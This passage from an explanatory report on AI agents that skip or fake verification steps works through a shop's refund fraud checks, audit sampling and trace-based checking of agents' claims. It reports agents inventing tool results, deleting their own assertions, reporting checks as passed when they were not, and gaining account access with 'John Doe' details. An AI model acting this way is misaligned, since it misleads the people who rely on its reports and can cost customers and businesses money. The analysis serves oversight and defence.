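| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 98.4% |

For 18 of the 19 models, skipping the call was the most common failure on tasks that needed a tool, ahead of ignoring the tool's result or adding invented details. The two Llama models made the opposite error on the control tasks, calling tools for almost everything. They also skipped more than a fifth of the calls they needed, so a model that calls tools constantly may still miss a necessary one. Some of these skips may be formatting errors, because Soni counts any response without a valid call as a skip.

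The rates may not carry over to the shop. The models tested include small commercial ones such as GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the strongest current ones. The tasks also concern things a model might remember. No model remembers a customer's grinder order, so it may be less likely to skip the search for one.

Two more models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no clean tool calls on the tasks that needed them. In several cases they still wrote "Per", followed by a tool's name and plausible values, as if they had called it. Soni left both out of the main results, partly because the software that reads Mistral's calls may have missed some. Gemini 3 Flash similarly invented results when researchers removed its verification tool, as described earlier.

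Agents that write code seem to skip checks much less often. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. The agents tried to check their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs. The researchers rebuilt each solution in a fresh environment and ran the official test on it. The agents' checks had caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and when a check found no error, the solution was right just 51.5% of the time. These averages imply that about 31% of first solutions were right, so a clean result made a right solution more likely, but by far less than someone reading "tests passed" in a log might assume.

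### Financial models that nobody recalculated

A spreadsheet can contain a check that has never run. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents build financial models of companies as workbooks, each with a page of self-checks. The agents wrote the workbooks with code, which can store a formula without calculating it. An agent had to recalculate the workbook to find out whether the balance sheet balanced, but the instructions didn't require this.

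The agents recalculated at least 417 of the 1,011 finished workbooks (41%), and nine agents never recalculated any. Among agents that recalculated fewer than half of their workbooks, 32.2% of balance sheets didn't balance, compared with 22.6% among the others. This compares different agents, so it doesn't show that recalculating caused the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 recalculated every workbook, but 40% of its balance sheets still didn't balance. In its model of General Motors, its check showed a gap that grew to about $60.6 billion. It ran out of turns while looking for the cause and delivered the workbook anyway.

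DeepSeek v4-flash built a financial model of Verizon with a gap of $83 billion to $96 billion in each forecast year. Recalculating the workbook would have shown "FAIL" five times on its checks page, but the agent never did so. One part of the study describes the agent as having known about the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the skipped recalculation.

Other agents ended up with checks that had stopped working or tested too little:

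- MiniMax M3 wrote a test that would halt its program if certain rows disagreed. It later deleted the test, noting "Proceeding without assertion."
- Hunyuan hy3 tried to recalculate with a command that accidentally shut itself down. Three attempts in a row returned "(ok, no output)", which a simple log would count as three successful checks.
- Step 3.7 Flash ran a script that printed "All final checks passed!" on a workbook with 14 spreadsheet errors.

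*MBABench-2.0* (2026), another test of financial spreadsheets, warns that a false "all clear" is worse for a client than no feedback. An earlier version, *MBABench* (2026), used software that validated formulas and recalculated the workbook automatically. Across more than 1,850 attempts, no finished file contained a formula error such as a division by zero. Avoiding such errors is easier than making a balance sheet balance, but the result shows the value of not leaving the agent to decide whether to run a check. The shop's software could likewise run the fraud check whenever the carrier's record contradicts a claim, without waiting for the model to request it.

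### When the record looks complete

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. A language model sorted 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models by type of failure. The available labels included "verification failure", for an agent that didn't fully verify its final answer, but no run received that label or one for a tool-use failure. Most were labelled reasoning errors, which is evidence against the idea that skipped checks explain most failures in this kind of work.

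A skipped check can be hard to notice when the failure is classed as something else or when the agent reports that other checks passed. In one run classed as a reasoning error, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted money after accepting a program director's report in place of the donor's written authorization that was required. In a practice task about a law firm, Muse Spark 1.1 never opened the document that set the firm's rules for recording certain costs. It reported that its comparisons with three other records "pass" and missed $23,500 in the wrong account. It had made those comparisons, so a reader would have had little reason to ask about the unopened document.

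A tight budget can end the work before any checking starts. When Benchek and colleagues limited Claude Fable 5 to $1 of model use per task, it scored zero on 38.8% of tasks and averaged 11.8%, compared with an average of 55.2% at $50. The software showed the model its remaining budget and prompted it for a final answer when the money ran out. The scores don't show which steps the model skipped, so a shop that caps spending per conversation should record when the cap ends a case early.

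An agent can also make a required lookup with invented details. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service in *The Verifier Tax*. They looked for identifiers, such as customer or order numbers, that the agent had made up or not obtained from the system. GPT-OSS-20B used such an identifier in 93.7% of its retail conversations, and GLM-4-9B did so in 45.9%. The definition may also include genuine order numbers that the customer typed, so these figures could overstate how often the models invented identifiers.

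In one case, a customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent searched for clearly invented details, the name "John Doe" and the ZIP code 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the test system accepted the details, gave the agent access to an account and scored the task as a success. A log of the conversation would contain a successful identity lookup, so counting tool calls would not reveal the problem.

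The researchers also tried having the same model, in a separate role, review each proposed action. If the reviewer rejected three proposals in a row, the software let the third through so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 conversations, but it is a dangerous default for payments. The shop's software should instead hold the refund after three rejections.

Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. The shop would need to relax this rule for the first record search, which has to use what the customer typed. It could apply the rule in full to the refund tool, so that the order number always comes from a real record.

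### Why a gate's own log can't reveal its misses

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 disputed claims a month, each for $120. The gate sends 200 to the fraud check, which correctly identifies 20 as false, and the shop pays the other 800 unchecked. The log contains results only for the 200, so it would look the same whether one of the 800 was false or 40 were. Forty false claims would cost the shop $4,800, six times the price of checking all 800.

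The shop can't use the results it has to estimate fraud among the unchecked claims, because the gate selected those 200 claims for being doubtful. Applying their 10% fraud rate to the rest would suggest 80 missed frauds, which is probably far too many.

Complaints won't reveal wrongly skipped fraud checks either, because a dishonest customer who kept both the grinder and the money won't complain. An honest customer who has to wait for a check may well complain, so the shop hears mostly about needless checks. If it also records every unchecked claim as honest and refits its confidence scores to those records, the scores will rise and the gate will skip even more checks.

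### Running some of the skipped checks anyway

The shop can find out what it is missing by running a random tenth of the skipped fraud checks anyway, as described earlier for record searches. For 800 skipped checks a month, this costs about $80. The software has to pick the claims, because the agent might pick easy ones.

If these audits find four false claims, the shop can estimate the total by dividing by the chance of selection, which gives 4 / 0.1 = 40. It can audit large refunds more often, as long as it divides by each group's own chance of selection. A false claim found among refunds audited half the time counts as two in the estimate.

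The fraud check's own mistakes also distort the count. If r is the true share of false claims, its 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate give:

share flagged = 0.9 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r)

r = (share flagged − 0.02) / 0.88

If the check flags 5% of audited claims, about 3.4% of all audited claims are fraudulent. When fraud is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, 1,000 audits would produce about 20 false alarms and perhaps one correct flag, so a person has to investigate each flag before the shop counts it as a miss.

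The shop may also find no misses at all. That doesn't prove the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If a share p of skipped checks would have found a false claim, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 audits find no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Turned around, the rule gives the number of clean audits needed to confirm that a threshold is safe:

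| Decision | Skip the tool above | Error rate allowed | Clean audits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a returns question without a record search | 90% | 10% | 30 | $1.50 |
| Pay $120 without a fraud check | 98.9% | 1.1% | About 270 | $270 |
| Pay $1,000 without a fraud check | 99.87% | 0.13% | About 2,250 | $2,250 |

The refund figures are optimistic because they are based on audits that catch every false claim. If audits catch 90%, the shop needs about 2,500 clean audits for the $1,000 refunds. A single confirmed fraud raises the upper bound on the fraud rate from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n, so the shop would need more than 3,500 audits. A good gate can easily fail this test. If its true fraud rate were 0.1%, comfortably within the limit, 2,250 audits would all be clean only about 11% of the time.

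For large refunds, the audits may not be worth doing. A shop that skipped the check on twenty $1,000 refunds a month would need more than nine years to collect 2,250 audits, even if it audited every one. By then the model, the customers and the fraud would have changed. Skipping the check saves at most $1.20 per claim, including the cost of false alarms, so the shop should check them all.

### Recording each skip and testing what the agent says

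To audit skipped checks, the software needs a list of them. It can write an entry whenever it considers a check and doesn't run it:

```
Claim:    4417, $120 refund, delivery disputed
Check:    fraud_check, NOT RUN
Reason:   gate (confidence 0.995, threshold 0.989)
Audit:    not selected (chance 0.10)
Result:   refund paid
```

Other reasons would be "no fraud result on file", "budget spent" and "backup provider used". If a backup was used, the entry should name it and give its result. Once the usual provider recovers, the shop can send it a random sample of these claims. Counting the reasons each day could show that most skips happen after the budget runs out at 10:00.

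The software can't record a skipped check if it never identified the check as due, so the shop should also use its payment records to look for missing checks. Each night, a program can take every refund on a disputed delivery and look for either a result from the usual fraud check or an entry explaining why the check wasn't run. A refund with neither needs investigating. These refunds should also be in the pool for random audits, because a sample drawn only from recorded skips would miss them.

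A checking model can follow a similar rule. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs such a model to report "unverified", with the reason, if it can't run the decisive test, and not to accept a weaker test that a wrong answer could pass.

Software can compare what the agent says with what it did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that breaks an assessment of an agent's work into single claims and tests them against the trace, the full record of a run. Code can check whether the agent called a named tool, with what arguments and result. It confirms that a call is missing by searching every recorded call. The system rejects claims that fail a check and sends claims that need interpretation to a language model.

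If the support agent writes "Our fraud check found no problems", the same method would look for a successful fraud check on that order and find none. The method should also compare the arguments, because in the "John Doe" case a test that only looked for an identity lookup would pass. Comparing the name in the lookup with the customer's real name would reveal the error.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) applied a test like this to ten claims from a working multi-agent system that an agent had fixed a bug. Four failed when a program searched for the named code and the place that used it. Ten claims are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the test takes little enough computation to run on every claim.

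Language models can catch errors that are harder to detect with code. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, gave each of several model judges one narrow question, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in a set of test runs. A single judge with a general prompt found at most 154. These counts leave out false alarms, which would take up employees' time. A judge's instructions also need to specify which checks a case requires, so the shop should include the rule about disputed deliveries. Otherwise, the judge may mistake a refund issued without a fraud check for an efficient run.
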